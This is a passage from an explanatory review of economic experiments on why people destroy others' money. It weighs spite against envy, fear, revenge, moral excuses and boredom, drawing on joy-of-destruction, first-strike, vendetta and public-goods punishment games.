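Celse found nearly the opposite. He paired 184 people with richer partners who could not burn them back. Burning the maximum cost the poorer player a quarter of their money and left the two with equal amounts. In one condition chance set the incomes, and in the other people earned them by clicking a mouse as fast as they could for a minute. The share who burned did not differ significantly, at 32 percent with chance and 39 percent with effort. But average burning was 3.3 with chance and 6.4 with effort, on a scale where 10 meant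 complete equality.

Celse's explanation is that envy hurts more when people have worked hard and still come out behind. The partner's lead may also have looked undeserved. The poorer player could earn at most €16, while the partner could earn up to €32, so effort was not the only reason for the gap. Either way, Celse's result shows that earning money through work doesn't reliably stop others from destroying it.

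### Workers who used a language model

Niszczota and Grützner (2026) ran a cleaner test of desert in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, in which the victims all had the same income and differed only in how they had earned it. They first recruited 143 people in the UK to count particular emojis in five crowded grids, for 20 pence per correct answer. Some worked unaided, while others could press a button to see Google Gemini's answer, which was always correct. The researchers then told 491 other people, from a representative UK sample, about workers who had got all five right and so earned a bonus of £1, or 100 tokens.

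Each of these deciders had 40 tokens and could spend them to cut a worker's bonus. Each token spent removed five from the bonus, the same price (0.2) as in the earlier two-player example. Each decider made 13 decisions, and the researchers carried out one of them. One decision concerned a worker with no access to the model. Six concerned workers whose use of the model the researchers had observed, ranging from none of the tasks to all five. The other six concerned workers who had reported their own use.

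Deciders destroyed just under 10 percent of the bonus when the worker had no access to the model. The table shows the average percentage for the other workers.

| Tasks done with the model | Observed use | Self-reported use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 3 | 24.6 | 23.8 |
| 4 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| 5 | 35.8 | 32.3 |

The price and the worker's bonus were the same in every row, and the workers could not retaliate. Neither a dislike of unequal payoffs nor fear of attack can therefore explain why people destroyed more than three times as much when the model had done all the work. The deciders evidently thought that these workers deserved less, although the rules allowed them to use the button. Deciders burned more the lazier they judged the workers to be. However, each decider saw all the levels of use side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat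 the workers differently.

People who said they had not used the model lost slightly more money than people whom the researchers had observed not using it. The difference is statistically significant, and Niszczota and Grützner attribute it to suspicion that some of the claims were false. As in Fehr's experiment, doubt about how someone earned their money seems to have been enough for others to destroy some of it.

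Deciders could be motivated by both desert and spite, because vengefulness is a kind of spite and some of them may have felt vengeful. The better evidence of generalized spite is the 10 percent that deciders took from workers who had counted every emoji themselves, though the median decider took nothing from these workers. Even 10 percent is probably too high an estimate of generalized spite, because deciders answered only 75 percent of the comprehension questions correctly on average, and some may have resented that a worker's bonus was 100 tokens when they had only 40.

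### Sorting people by motive

Another way to separate the motives is to have each person make several choices in which different motives would lead to different decisions. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025) did this with 300 Czech and Slovak undergraduates in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*.

The experiment had three parts, whose order varied between sessions. In one, the students played a simultaneous game in which both players had 60 crowns, about €2.30, and could burn 30 of the other's at no cost to themselves. Each student then estimated how likely the partner was to burn. In another part, with a new partner, they said whether they would burn if that partner had chosen to burn and if the partner had not. In a third, they had 30 crowns and could burn 30 of the 60 belonging to someone who had no decision to make. The students' choices in these last two parts are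 used to sort them into types.

| Type | Partner burned | Partner did not burn | Richer, inactive partner | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | 45.3% |
| Reciprocal | Burns | Keeps | Keeps | 45% |
| Inequality-averse | Burns | Keeps | Burns | 6% |
| Spiteful | Burns | Burns | Burns | 1.7% |

The remaining 2 percent made inconsistent choices. "Spiteful" here covers both people who want to harm others and people who want to end up ahead of them, since both motives can lead to the same choices. "Nice" probably includes some selfish people who didn't burn money because they had no reason to.

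Only 8.6 percent of the students, or about 26 people, burned in the ordinary game. Reciprocal students made up 58 percent of these burners and spiteful students 19 percent, which was much higher than the spiteful share of all students. Among the reciprocal and inequality-averse students, each additional percentage point of burning they expected raised their own chance of burning by about half a percentage point.

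The spiteful students also scored lower than the rest on a standard empathy questionnaire, while the other types had similar scores. This suggests that the label reflects a real difference between people, but only five of the 300 students (1.7 percent) were classified as spiteful, so the true share in a similar population could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 4 percent. Among the reciprocal and inequality-averse students, the less empathetic were more likely to burn than others who thought an attack equally likely.

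Because burning was free, even a very weak taste for harm should have shown up, which makes the low figure for spite more convincing. Free burning also makes the 45 percent harder to interpret. Staněk and colleagues do not regard reciprocal students as antisocial, since they leave peaceful partners alone. Many of them may still be vengeful in Macé and colleagues' sense, because hitting back at an anonymous partner they will never meet again deters nobody. We do not know how much they would have paid for revenge.

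The share of people who burn money also depends on the setting. Fewer than one in ten of these students burned the money of a richer partner who could do nothing to them, even though burning was free. About a third of Celse's subjects did so at a cost. One possible reason is that Celse's subjects made only one decision, which was about burning, so some may have felt that the experimenter expected them to burn. Staněk and colleagues tried to weaken that impression by having the students play a different game first.

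## Destroying money when both players are equal

Unequal incomes give people reasons to burn money that have nothing to do with spite. The joy-of-destruction game removes those reasons by giving both players the same amount, at least on average. If some players still destroy, the case for calling them spiteful is an argument by elimination:

1. They gain no money by destroying.
2. The other player has done nothing that deserves punishment.
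3. Destroying doesn't reduce any inequality.
4. They are not afraid of what the other player will do.
5. They understood the choice and made it deliberately.
6. So they value the other player's loss.

The conclusion follows only if the list covers every other motive and the experiment excludes each one. The rules of the game can guarantee that destruction doesn't pay, but whether most of the other motives are excluded depends on what players believe. In a one-round game nobody has done anything wrong yet, but a player who expects an attack may want to punish it in advance. The same expectation can make inequality aversion a possible motive again, as explained earlier.

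### Rating advertisements in Tilburg

Abbink and Sadrieh ran the first joy-of-destruction experiment with 40 undergraduates at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. They paired the students anonymously for the whole session. In each round, the students first earned money by rating magazine advertisements for a marketing study. They were randomly assigned one, two or three questionnaires, which paid 80 cents each. Each student then chose how much of the partner's money to destroy, from nothing up to 80 cents, at no cost to themselves. The ratings took much longer than the destruction choice, and Abbink and Sadrieh hoped this would prevent boredom and keep students from guessing what the experimenters wanted to see.

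In the open treatment, students saw how much their partner had destroyed. In the hidden treatment, a random draw also destroyed between nothing and €1.60 of each student's money, and students saw only their total loss. These students earned €1.20 per questionnaire, which on average made up for the random losses. The open treatment ran for ten rounds, but the hidden one ran for only eight because time ran out.

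Students destroyed something in 8.5 percent of decisions in the open treatment and 39.4 percent in the hidden one. Destruction soon became rare in the open treatment, where it provoked immediate retaliation, but showed no sign of declining in the hidden one. Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that students in the open treatment had held back for fear of retaliation, and that the hidden treatment had revealed a pleasure in being nasty.

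The students' earnings in the experiment were equal only on average, and a student with a single questionnaire had a two-thirds chance of being poorer than their partner. If envy had driven the destruction, these students should have destroyed the most. In the hidden treatment they destroyed 14 cents on average, compared with 22 cents for students with two questionnaires and 13 cents for those with three, and none of the differences were significant. This is fair evidence against inequality aversion, but it does not exclude rivalry. A student who wants to be ahead will destroy a partner's money when doing so is free, whatever they have earned. Abbink and Sadrieh replied that people usually dislike being ahead as well as being behind, but even Fehr and Schmidt accepted that some people enjoy being ahead.

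Revenge is harder to rule out in a repeated game. In the hidden treatment, students who had just lost a lot did not destroy noticeably more than others, so they don't seem to have been retaliating. Abbink and Sadrieh acknowledged that the students may still have destroyed money because they expected their partner to do the same.

The hidden treatment also did not remove all fear of being caught. The random draw could not take more than €1.60, so any larger loss showed that the partner had destroyed something. With 17 equally likely draws, a student who destroyed 10 cents had a 1-in-17 chance of exposure, while one who destroyed the full 80 cents had an 8-in-17 chance. Destruction also jumped in the last round of both treatments, when nobody could retaliate any more. If students in the hidden treatment had felt completely safe, they would have had no reason to wait. The jump may have been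 due to chance, though, because Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, found no last-round effect in 16 papers with round-by-round data.

The amounts destroyed are also odd for a spiteful player. Students in the hidden treatment destroyed 20.4 percent of the maximum overall, or about half the maximum each time they destroyed anything. Linearly spiteful students would destroy all 80 cents every time, because destroying the money costs them nothing. Some students may have destroyed less to avoid being found out.

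The experiment was also small. If the students split evenly between the treatments, the 39.4 percent is 63 of 160 decisions by 20 people. Nearly everyone may have destroyed money now and then, or eight people may have done so in almost every round.

### One round, with a price

Abbink and Herrmann removed two of these difficulties by letting people play only once and charging them for destruction. Both players started with the same amount, and each could pay 1 to remove 5 from the other. The players were students at three Ukrainian universities, according to Straatman's *Do Antisocial preferences exist?* (2012).

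This experiment also had an open and a hidden treatment. In the hidden one, the other player's money might be destroyed at random anyway. According to *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of joy-of-destruction experiments, 10 percent of players destroyed money in the open treatment and 25.8 percent did in the hidden one.

Hiding had protected students in Tilburg from retaliation, but nobody could retaliate in this game because it ended after one choice. Abbink and Herrmann therefore proposed that destroying money has a moral cost, such as guilt or shame, and that the chance of nature doing the damage reduces this cost. The victim can't tell who is responsible, and the destroyer can reason that the money might have been lost anyway.

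A little algebra shows why they needed some explanation of this kind. Let m be the moral cost, in units of money. In the open treatment, a player with spite weight s destroys if

5s > 1 + m

Now suppose that nature will destroy the same 5 with probability q if the player doesn't. The player's choice makes a difference only when nature would have spared the money, so the condition becomes

5s(1 − q) > 1 + m

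If m stayed the same, hiding would make destruction less attractive, because the player would pay the full price for harm that might have happened anyway. With q at one third, the price of each unit of extra harm rises from 0.2 to 0.3. A fixed spite weight and a fixed m therefore predict less destruction in the hidden treatment, but Abbink and Herrmann found more than twice as much. A fall in the moral cost m can explain this. For a player with s = 0.5, the harm in the open treatment is worth 2.5, which is less than the price of 1 plus a moral cost of 2, so they keep their money. In the hidden treatment the harm is worth only 1.67, but if m falls to 0.5, the price and moral cost total 1.5, so they destroy.

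Other experiments also suggest that people behave worse when they have an excuse. Jeon and Mago compare the result to a study by Dana, Weber and Kuang, in which people dividing money with someone else became less generous when they could hide their selfishness. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues found that people were more willing to pay to harm others when they decided in a group. Jeon and Mago report that the rate rose from roughly 4 percent to 13 percent in experiments with more than 10,000 participants, and dropped again when the group had to justify its choice. People can disown responsibility more easily in a group, much as they can when chance may have caused the damage.

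### A preference or an excuse?

One could object that the hidden treatment creates the behavior it measures. Most people never get the chance to harm a stranger when a random draw could be blamed for the loss, and perhaps a player who destroys money only with that excuse isn't really spiteful.

But an excuse can't be the whole explanation, because a selfish player with no moral qualms still wouldn't pay 1 to destroy someone else's money. Players who pay must get something out of destroying, and the excuse only makes it easier for them to do it. Macé and colleagues count an agent as spiteful if it wants others to lose under at least some conditions, and being safe from blame is one such condition. On that definition, the open treatment underestimates how many people are spiteful, because it counts only those whose spite outweighs their conscience.

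What players are getting for their money may not be the other's loss, however. One possibility is satisfaction at hitting back in advance. Abbink and Herrmann asked players whether they expected the other to destroy. In the open treatment, 85.7 percent of those who destroyed said yes, and in the hidden treatment 56.3 percent did. Multiplying these figures by the destruction frequencies gives the shares of all players:

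| | Open | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed and expected the other to destroy | 9% | 15% |
| Destroyed without expecting it | 1% | 11% |
| All who destroyed | 10% | 26% |

Ten of the 16 extra percentage points came from players who did not expect to be victims. Fear and anticipated revenge therefore explain nearly all of the destruction in the open treatment but less than half of the increase. The figures are rough, because few people destroyed in the open treatment (85.7 percent is 6 out of 7, or 12 out of 14). The players' stated beliefs may also be a poor guide to their motives, since someone who has decided to destroy may take comfort in thinking that others would too.

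Letting only one player destroy removes the fear of attack more cleanly. In the destructor game of Kessler, Ruiz-Martos and Skuse, which Straatman describes, participants earned 1,000 tokens each by filling in a personality questionnaire. Half of them could then destroy 20 or 40 percent of a passive partner's tokens, and some of the victims also lost tokens to random destruction. The game was one of six tasks, and 15.5 percent of those who could destroy did so. Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago found a similar rate, about 11 percent, when they let more than 400 Americans reduce a passive stranger's income for free. Some other one-sided experiments, including first-strike games, in which an attack also disarms the victim, have found almost no destruction. Together, these results show at most that a minority of people sometimes destroy an equal's money when they face no threat themselves.

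### Destroying for something to do

The strongest objection to the argument by elimination is that its list of motives is incomplete. The only thing participants can do in the experiment is destroy another person's money, so if they decline, they do nothing. Some may destroy money because they are bored or curious, or because they assume that the experimenter wouldn't have offered the option unless people were supposed to use it.

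Let e be what a player would pay just to act, whatever the effect on the other person. In Abbink and Herrmann's open treatment, the player then destroys if

5s + e > 1 + m

When the price and the amount of damage are both fixed, researchers can't tell s and e apart. A player with s = 0.4 and e = 0 makes the same choice as one with s = 0 and e = 2. Jeon and Mago's model includes satisfaction from the act itself and satisfaction from the size of the damage. They interpret the Tilburg results as evidence of satisfaction from the act, which they call an intrinsic joy of destruction, but a satisfaction that doesn't depend on the damage could just as well be relief from boredom.

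The objection is strongest against Abbink and Herrmann's game, in which players had nothing else to do. The Tilburg students had plenty to do, but when they reached the destruction choice, their only alternative to doing nothing was still to destroy. There is direct evidence that boredom matters. Jeon and Mago report that destruction fell significantly when Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer gave players a second activity alongside the game.

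Sadrieh and Schröder (2012), in *The Desire to Influence Others*, let people help others as well as harm them. They recruited 170 people leaving a university cafeteria. Half were deciders, who received 20 tokens (€4) each, and half were receivers, who had no choices to make and so posed no threat. Each decider faced ten choices. In five, the decider could pay between 1 and 5 tokens to raise a receiver's expected payoff by the same amount, and in the other five, to lower it. A random draw picked one choice to carry out. Receivers drew their payment from a bag of differently numbered balls, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had interfered.

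Destroying one unit of the other player's money cost the decider one unit, a much higher price than in the other experiments. No rival or inequality-averse player of the kinds described earlier would pay it. A linearly spiteful decider would pay it only with a spite weight above 1, which means caring more about a stranger's loss than about an equal gain of their own.

Sadrieh and Schröder analyzed the 50 deciders whose choices followed a consistent order and left out the other 35, a large number that suggests some people chose carelessly. Of the 50, 20 paid to destroy at least one token. They did so about as often whether the receiver had 8, 20 or 32 tokens, so envy does not explain it. The destruction is weaker evidence of spite than it first appears, because 17 of the 20 also paid to give tokens away, and those who gave more also destroyed more (the correlation was 0.94). Only three people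 destroyed without ever giving, while 12 only gave and 18 did neither.

No single spite weight can describe the 17 who both destroyed and gave, because paying to destroy a token at this price requires s above 1 and paying to give one requires s below −1. Sadrieh and Schröder argue that these people have a "desire to influence others" and enjoy changing someone's fortune in either direction. That desire is hard to distinguish from a wish to do something. Deciders were also more willing to pay for small changes than for large ones. This would fit someone with e = 2 and no interest in the receiver, who would pay 1 token to make a change but not 5. It would also fit someone who enjoys harm but soon has enough of it.

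Two follow-up experiments gave similar results. In one, receivers learned every choice the decider had made. More deciders gave, but 7 of 17 still destroyed, about the same share as before, and all seven also gave. Hiding choices had made a large difference in Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, so the lack of a difference here is puzzling, though 17 people are too few for a firm conclusion. Across all the experiments, 35 of 96 consistent deciders destroyed something, and only three of the 35 never gave.

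The other follow-up asked deciders what they thought the experimenter wanted. Sadrieh and Schröder found no significant link between these beliefs and destruction, and the published version of the study, Sadrieh and Schröder (2016), also concludes that perceived pressure from the experimenter does not affect antisocial behavior. Their figures make such pressure harder to dismiss. Deciders destroyed money in 8 of the 23 cases in which they believed the experimenter wanted them to, but in only 11 of the 108 in which they believed the experimenter wanted them to leave the payoff alone. Only 29 people made these choices, so the gap could be chance, but the experiment was also too small to rule out an effect. Pressure can't explain all the destruction, since 11 of the 24 destructive choices went against what the decider thought the experimenter wanted.

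Karakostas and colleagues cite this study as one that controlled for the "doing something" motive and still found antisocial behavior. The control is imperfect because each of the ten choices offered only one action, so a person who disliked doing nothing could give in some and destroy in others, as most of the destroyers did. A stricter test would offer giving, destroying and doing nothing in a single choice. Zhang and Ortmann, in *Pro-social or anti-social, or both?*, changed players' options and found that this strongly affected how much they gave but had a much weaker effect on how much they destroyed. Destruction therefore seems to be more than a substitute for an action missing from the game.

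### Differences between treatments

Karakostas and colleagues concede that some players in the simplest games may destroy money just to have something to do. They reply that researchers mostly care about differences between treatments, which this motive cannot explain. In both of Abbink and Herrmann's treatments, the only action players could take was to destroy money, so any destruction caused by boredom should have been equally common in both. Something else must account for the rise in the destruction rate from 10 to 26 percent.

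The reply defends the finding that hiding matters better than it defends spite as the explanation, because a lower moral cost can also lead a bored player to destroy. In the condition above, lowering m makes destruction more likely whether the satisfaction comes from 5s or from e. Suppose that a player has no spite and e = 2. With a moral cost of 1.5 they keep their money, and with a moral cost of 0.5 they destroy. This player contributes to the difference between the treatments without caring whether the other person loses anything, so the difference shows that something was holding people back but not why they wanted to destroy.

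These experiments also do not show how much of the 26 percent, or of the 39 percent in Tilburg, reflects a wish to see someone lose. Subtracting the open rate from the hidden rate does not give that share, because bored players may account for part of the difference and some of the players who destroy money openly may be spiteful.

An experimenter could estimate e by charging people for an action that harms nobody. The closest evidence is from *Rage against the machine* (Sanjaya, 2022), in which 127 Indonesians living in Melbourne each received 25 Australian dollars and could pay 1 dollar to destroy 10 of a partner's. Each participant made five decisions, four about different kinds of human partner and one about a computer that chose at random. Twenty percent paid to destroy the computer's money. Sixteen percent paid to destroy the money of at least one of their four human partners, but the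 rate for each human partner was only about 9 percent.

Participants destroyed the computer's money more often than a human's. They would have left the computer alone if they only wanted someone to lose, so the result fits better with people enjoying the act itself and being restrained by conscience when the victim was human. However, Sanjaya had included the computer to make losses less upsetting and did not expect this result. Participants also saw the human and computer partners side by side, and some may have wanted to punish a machine that destroyed money at random. The study is therefore only weak evidence that much destruction has little to do with the victim.

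Six percent of the participants, about eight people, destroyed a human partner's money but not the computer's. Boredom is a poor explanation for their choices, because destroying the computer's money would have relieved it just as well. Some of them may have expected the human to destroy their money, since participants who expected to lose money were much more likely to destroy money themselves.

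## Harm done from fear and harm done in return

In the games described so far, players who expect an attack cannot protect themselves by attacking. Outside the laboratory, striking first may disable an enemy, and hitting back may discourage the next attack. Players can do harm without spite, either pre-emptively, because they expect the other to strike, or in retaliation, because the other already has.

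In the earlier game, A and B each start with 10 and can pay 1 to remove 5 from the other. The table shows what A ends up with in four situations.

| Situation | A holds back | A strikes |
|---|---|---|
| B has done nothing and cannot strike | 10 | 9 |
| B is about to strike, and A's strike would disarm B | 5 | 9 |
| B has struck once and will strike again unless A answers | 0 | 4 |
| B has struck once and cannot strike again | 5 | 4 |

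A player who cares only about money strikes in the second situation, as pre-emption, and in the third, as retaliation used as a deterrent. In the fourth, striking is still retaliation, but it costs 1 and prevents nothing, so a player who strikes wants revenge, which Macé and colleagues count as a kind of spite. Only a strike in the first situation suggests hostility toward someone who has done no harm.

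### Pushing the button first

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) used a game to study harm done from fear. Two strangers each had 1,500 yen and 60 seconds to push a button on their screens. Whoever pushed first paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer push. If neither pushed, both kept their 1,500 yen.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a replication of the experiment, found that almost half of the players pushed when both members of a pair could. When only one member could push, and so had nothing to fear, just 1 of 26 did. In both conditions a player paid 100 yen to remove 1,000, a price of 0.1, so anyone with a spite weight above 0.1 had a reason to push whether or not the other player was dangerous. With only 26 people, the true share who would attack a harmless stranger could be as high as 20 percent, but the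 gap between the two conditions is far too large to be chance.

In her thesis, Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes staying passive as the choice that maximizes a player's benefit. That is true only if the other player is unlikely to push. Let q be the probability that the other player pushes at once, and suppose both are equally fast. Waiting is worth

1,500 − 1,000q

A player who pushes ends up with 1,400 if the other waits, and with an even chance of 1,400 or 500 if both push. Pushing is therefore worth

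1,400 − 450q

Pushing has the higher expected payoff when q is above 2/11, or about 18 percent. If half of the other players push, pushing earns 1,175 yen on average and waiting earns 1,000. The players who pushed may have been frightened, but they also chose the option with the higher expected payoff.

This makes the game different from the joy-of-destruction game, where keeping is the best choice whatever the other player does. Here there are two equilibria, one in which both players wait and one in which both push, and a little spite can move people from the first to the second. Suppose 4 percent of people would push out of spite. That alone gives nobody else a reason to push. But if another 15 percent overestimate how common spite is and push to protect themselves, the total reaches 19 percent, and even a player who knows the true figures and cares only about money should push. As in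 the gunslingers' commitment problem, most of the people who push would have preferred that both players wait.

In the replication, with 176 students at Hokkaido University, each player had 1,000 yen and the victim lost 500 instead of 1,000. By the same arithmetic, pushing now pays only if q is above one third. Fewer players pushed, 19.3 percent, and at that rate waiting was worth about 904 yen on average and pushing about 861. The drop fits with fear as the motive, since a smaller possible loss is less frightening. It is less clear evidence against spite, because the price of harm also doubled, from 0.1 to 0.2 yen per yen destroyed.

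After the game, the students rated on a seven-point scale how worried they had been that their partner would push first. Those who pushed averaged 5.5 and those who did not averaged 3.7. The students also said how satisfied they would be if both players kept 1,000 yen, and if they themselves pushed first and took home 900. A spiteful student should prefer pushing first. Of the 34 who pushed, 17 preferred that both players keep their 1,000 yen, 12 were equally satisfied with either outcome, and 5 preferred pushing first.

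*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* counts only those five as spiteful, which may be too few. A student who gave up 100 yen to remove 500 from someone else may be equally satisfied with the two outcomes, as a student with a spite weight of 0.2 would be. But 100 yen was worth about 90 US cents, and some of the 12 may not have cared about it. People who have just attacked a stranger also have a motive to say they were afraid.

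The same experiments tested for group-specific spite by dividing students according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. In the replication, students attacked members of their own group and of the other group at exactly the same rate. In the original, the rates were 29 and 32 percent, not a significant difference. Students had little reason to hate each other over a taste in paintings, however, and groups with a history of fighting might well behave differently.

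### Fear when attacking gives no protection

Players who fear an attack may attack to protect themselves, or because they resent the attack they expect and want the attacker to suffer for it. These two motives occur together in the button game. Caldara, McBride and colleagues (2017) separated them in *A Study of the Triggers of Conflict and Emotional Reactions*, though this was not their aim.

Participants at the University of California, Irvine, each earned $10 by adding up numbers. In the baseline treatment, only one member of each pair could pay $1 to destroy between $1 and $10 of the other's money. Three of 43 did so, or 7 percent. In the fear treatment, both members could do this, and they decided at the same time. Ten of 56 did so, or 18 percent. Destroying the other player's money did not protect one's own, because both decisions took effect.

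The rise from 7 to 18 percent (p = 0.056) is weak evidence that the threat mattered. If it did, self-defense can't be the reason, because striking first gave no protection in this game. Players may have been taking revenge in advance, or may have disliked ending up poorer than an attacker. In the button game, where pushing first kept the player safe, the rise was much larger, from 4 percent to about half. The comparison is risky because the experiments were run in different countries, but it suggests that most first strikes are defensive.

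The lowest price of harm in the baseline treatment was $1 to remove $10, the same ratio (0.1) as in the original button game. Across the two experiments, 4 of 69 people (about 6 percent) attacked someone who could not attack them. Caldara and colleagues also ran a third treatment that gave people an excuse. The victim was still powerless, but there was a one-third chance that the computer would destroy some of the money, and the victim never learned what caused a loss. The share of people who destroyed money rose to 20 percent (8 of 41). None of them had anything to fear, so the increase supports Abbink and Herrmann's view that hiding the culprit makes people less morally reluctant to do harm. It also means that 6 percent is probably an underestimate of the share of people who are spiteful.

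All of these rates look small beside the fourth treatment, in which players could keep whatever they took. There, 72 percent paid the dollar.

### A standoff lasting many rounds

Abbink and de Haan (2014) extended the first-strike game to many rounds in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*. Two players built up earnings, and either could "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim lost everything earned so far, could earn very little from then on, and could never deactivate the attacker. The attacker gained no money.

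If both players care only about money, and each knows this about the other, neither strikes. A strike in the last round can't protect a player from later harm, because no rounds follow. Both players can therefore expect peace in that round, so they have nothing to fear in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument fails if one player suspects that the other might strike for some reason of their own. The victim's losses are so large that even a faint suspicion may be enough to prompt a strike, and each player must also consider that the other may have the same suspicion about them.

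Abbink and de Haan ran four treatments to separate spite, the fear of spite, and trust. They found no "pure nastiness" but a strong fear of it. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that this fear led as many as 80 percent of subjects to strike. Mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably.

This result seems at odds with the pleasure in nastiness that Abbink and Sadrieh inferred from their Tilburg experiment. The difference may arise because a strike here ruins the victim, whereas the Tilburg students could take at most 80 cents at a time. A player who enjoys petty harm may be unwilling to ruin someone, and a constant spite weight does not allow for that. It may also matter that a random draw could conceal what the Tilburg students did.

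### Feuds

Fear explains why a player might strike first, but Bolle, Tan and Zizzo designed the game in *Vendettas* to study why fights continue when both sides are losing, which fear doesn't explain. Each player starts with some probability of winning a prize, and the two take turns deciding whether to steal some of the other's chance of winning, at a cost. According to Karakostas and colleagues, the game ends when neither player steals in two consecutive periods or when nothing is left to steal.

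An invented example shows why stealing back is a poor idea. Each player has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a thief who takes 10 percentage points gains only 5, while the other 5 are lost. A steals once, which leaves A with 55 and B with 40. If B steals back, both have 45. They are level again, as they were when A first decided to steal, so B should expect A to steal again. That would leave A with 50 and B with 35, and B would have done better to accept the first loss and let the game end. Each full exchange lowers both players' chances by 5 points.

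Karakostas and colleagues report the formal prediction that players who start out equal and reason correctly to the end of the game will not steal back, whether they are selfish, altruistic, inequality-averse or inclined to reciprocate.

The players did steal back. In the 2010 version of the study, 60 to 80 percent of games ended in the worst possible outcome, whether or not the players had started level. The 2014 version puts the figure at two thirds and reports that negative emotions played an important part and that cooling-off periods reduced aggression. Vendetta games have the highest destruction rate of the six game types that Karakostas and colleagues reviewed, at 60 percent of decisions.

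Spiteful players would also end up ruined, so the ruin alone does not identify the motive. The effect of cooling off suggests that the feuds come from vengefulness, because anger fades during a pause, while a player who always values a stranger's loss should value it just as much afterward. The first theft is harder to classify, because a thief in this game may only want a better chance of winning and not care about the victim at all.

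### Growing up near checkpoints

Any differences in how vengeful people are may come partly from their experience. In *Conflict and reciprocity*, Cavatorta, Zizzo and Daoud (2023) had adolescents in the West Bank play experimental games, including a vendetta game. They compared those who had to cross military checkpoints on the way to school with those who did not, using the crossings as a measure of exposure to the conflict.

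The adolescents who crossed checkpoints were more likely to retaliate against unfriendly actions and more cooperative in response to friendly ones, as King's College London reported in *Study finds exposure to conflict linked to retaliatory behaviour in children*. A higher spite weight toward everyone would explain the retaliation but not the cooperation. Levine's formula can accommodate both, since people with a higher λ treat kind people better and hostile people worse.

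An earlier version of the study attributes part of the effect to beliefs, because adolescents who had seen more violence expected different behavior from others, so some of what looks like revenge may be fear. The comparison also depends on the two groups being otherwise similar, and families with a checkpoint between home and the nearest school may differ in other ways.

### Punishing people who contribute

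Retaliation is especially hard to recognize when people working on a joint project can punish each other. Most of that punishment falls on those who contribute too little, but some, called antisocial punishment, falls on those who contribute a lot. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) presents the best-known evidence, from the same experiment run in 16 cities.

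Groups of four played together for ten rounds. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so contributing one cost the giver 0.6 tokens and made the group 0.6 richer. If everyone contributed everything, each player got 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The players then saw what the others had contributed and could pay 1 token to remove 3 from any of them. They did not learn who had punished them.

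Herrmann and colleagues called punishment antisocial when the victim had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Antisocial punishment was rare in cities such as Boston. In some others, including Muscat and Athens, people punished high contributors about as much as low ones, and in some places this cancelled the usual benefit of punishment for cooperation. With punishment available, players in Boston contributed about 18 of their 20 tokens on average, and players in Athens about 6. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

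Players may harm others for at least two reasons besides spite. They may fear being harmed themselves, or they may be returning harm. A player who pays 1 to remove 3 from someone else must have a spite weight above one third if spite is the only motive, but not necessarily if there are others. Higher rates of harm in some cities therefore don't by themselves show that people there are more spiteful.

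One possible motive is revenge. Someone who gave little and lost tokens for it may guess that the high contributors were responsible and punish them in the next round. Cities could then differ because their residents react differently to punishment from strangers, even if those residents feel no hostility toward people who haven't punished them.

The other is expected gain. Suppose two players each contribute 10 tokens and one punishes the other. This counts as antisocial because the victim gave as much as the punisher. But if the victim responds by contributing all 20, the punisher earns an extra 4 tokens in every remaining round, for a single payment of 1. A person who punishes an average contributor may be hostile, or may expect that player, unlike the free riders, to respond by giving more. Karakostas and colleagues left games of this kind out of their meta-analysis partly for this reason.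 They did include games with a further stage in which players could punish again, because punishment at that stage is generally driven by revenge.

The timing of punishment helps a little in distinguishing spite from other motives. In the last round, players cannot be punishing for future gains, but they may be retaliating for something that happened in the previous nine rounds. Nobody has been punished before the first round, though players may then punish in the hope of gaining later. The most telling case would be first-round punishment of someone who has already given all 20 tokens, because it also cannot be meant to make the victim give more. Even then, a player who contributed nothing might expect the generous player to punish them, and might punish that player in anticipation.

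### Telling fear, revenge and unprovoked harm apart

An experimenter can separate these motives by independently varying whether B can harm A and whether B has already harmed A. The table lists the motives that remain in each case. It leaves out envy, boredom and error, which need separate controls.

| | B can still strike | B cannot strike |
|---|---|---|
| **B has harmed A** | Fear, deterrence, revenge, generalized spite | Revenge, generalized spite |
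| **B has not harmed A** | Fear, generalized spite | Generalized spite |

The bottom row shows the effect of fear by comparing attacks on a dangerous stranger with attacks on a harmless one. Simunovic and colleagues made this comparison. The right-hand column shows the effect of revenge by comparing attacks on a harmless person who has already done damage with attacks on one who has not. Staněk and colleagues came close to this comparison with their reciprocal students, who burned only in response to burning and had nothing left to fear. Isolating generalized spite requires removing both fear and revenge, as in the bottom right cell, where 6 percent of people attacked.

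The differences are inexact measures of fear, because a threat also gives players an excuse to attack. Suppose a player has a spite weight of 0.2 and can pay 1 to remove 10 from someone, so the harm is worth 2 to them. If the victim is harmless, the player also feels a moral reluctance equivalent to losing 1.5. Together with the payment, that makes 2.5, so they hold back. If the victim is armed, the player can call the attack self-defense. If that lowers their reluctance to 0.5, the total falls to 1.5 and they attack, although they are not afraid. Their attack would appear in the comparison as an effect of fear. In Caldara and colleagues' experiment, an excuse without any threat raised destruction by 13 percentage points. If an excuse had the same effect in the button game, it would account for over a quarter of the apparent effect of fear.

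The experimenter must also disarm B completely, because only weakening B can have the opposite effect. In the arms-race game of Abbink and colleagues, players could buy one "rocket" per round, and a player with more rockets than the other could strike safely. With equal numbers, a strike destroyed both players. When one player started half a rocket ahead, the strike rate rose sharply. The stronger player could now strike without retaliation and had a reason to do so, because the weaker player could still catch up if the stronger one stopped buying.

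## How often people destroy, and what changes the rate

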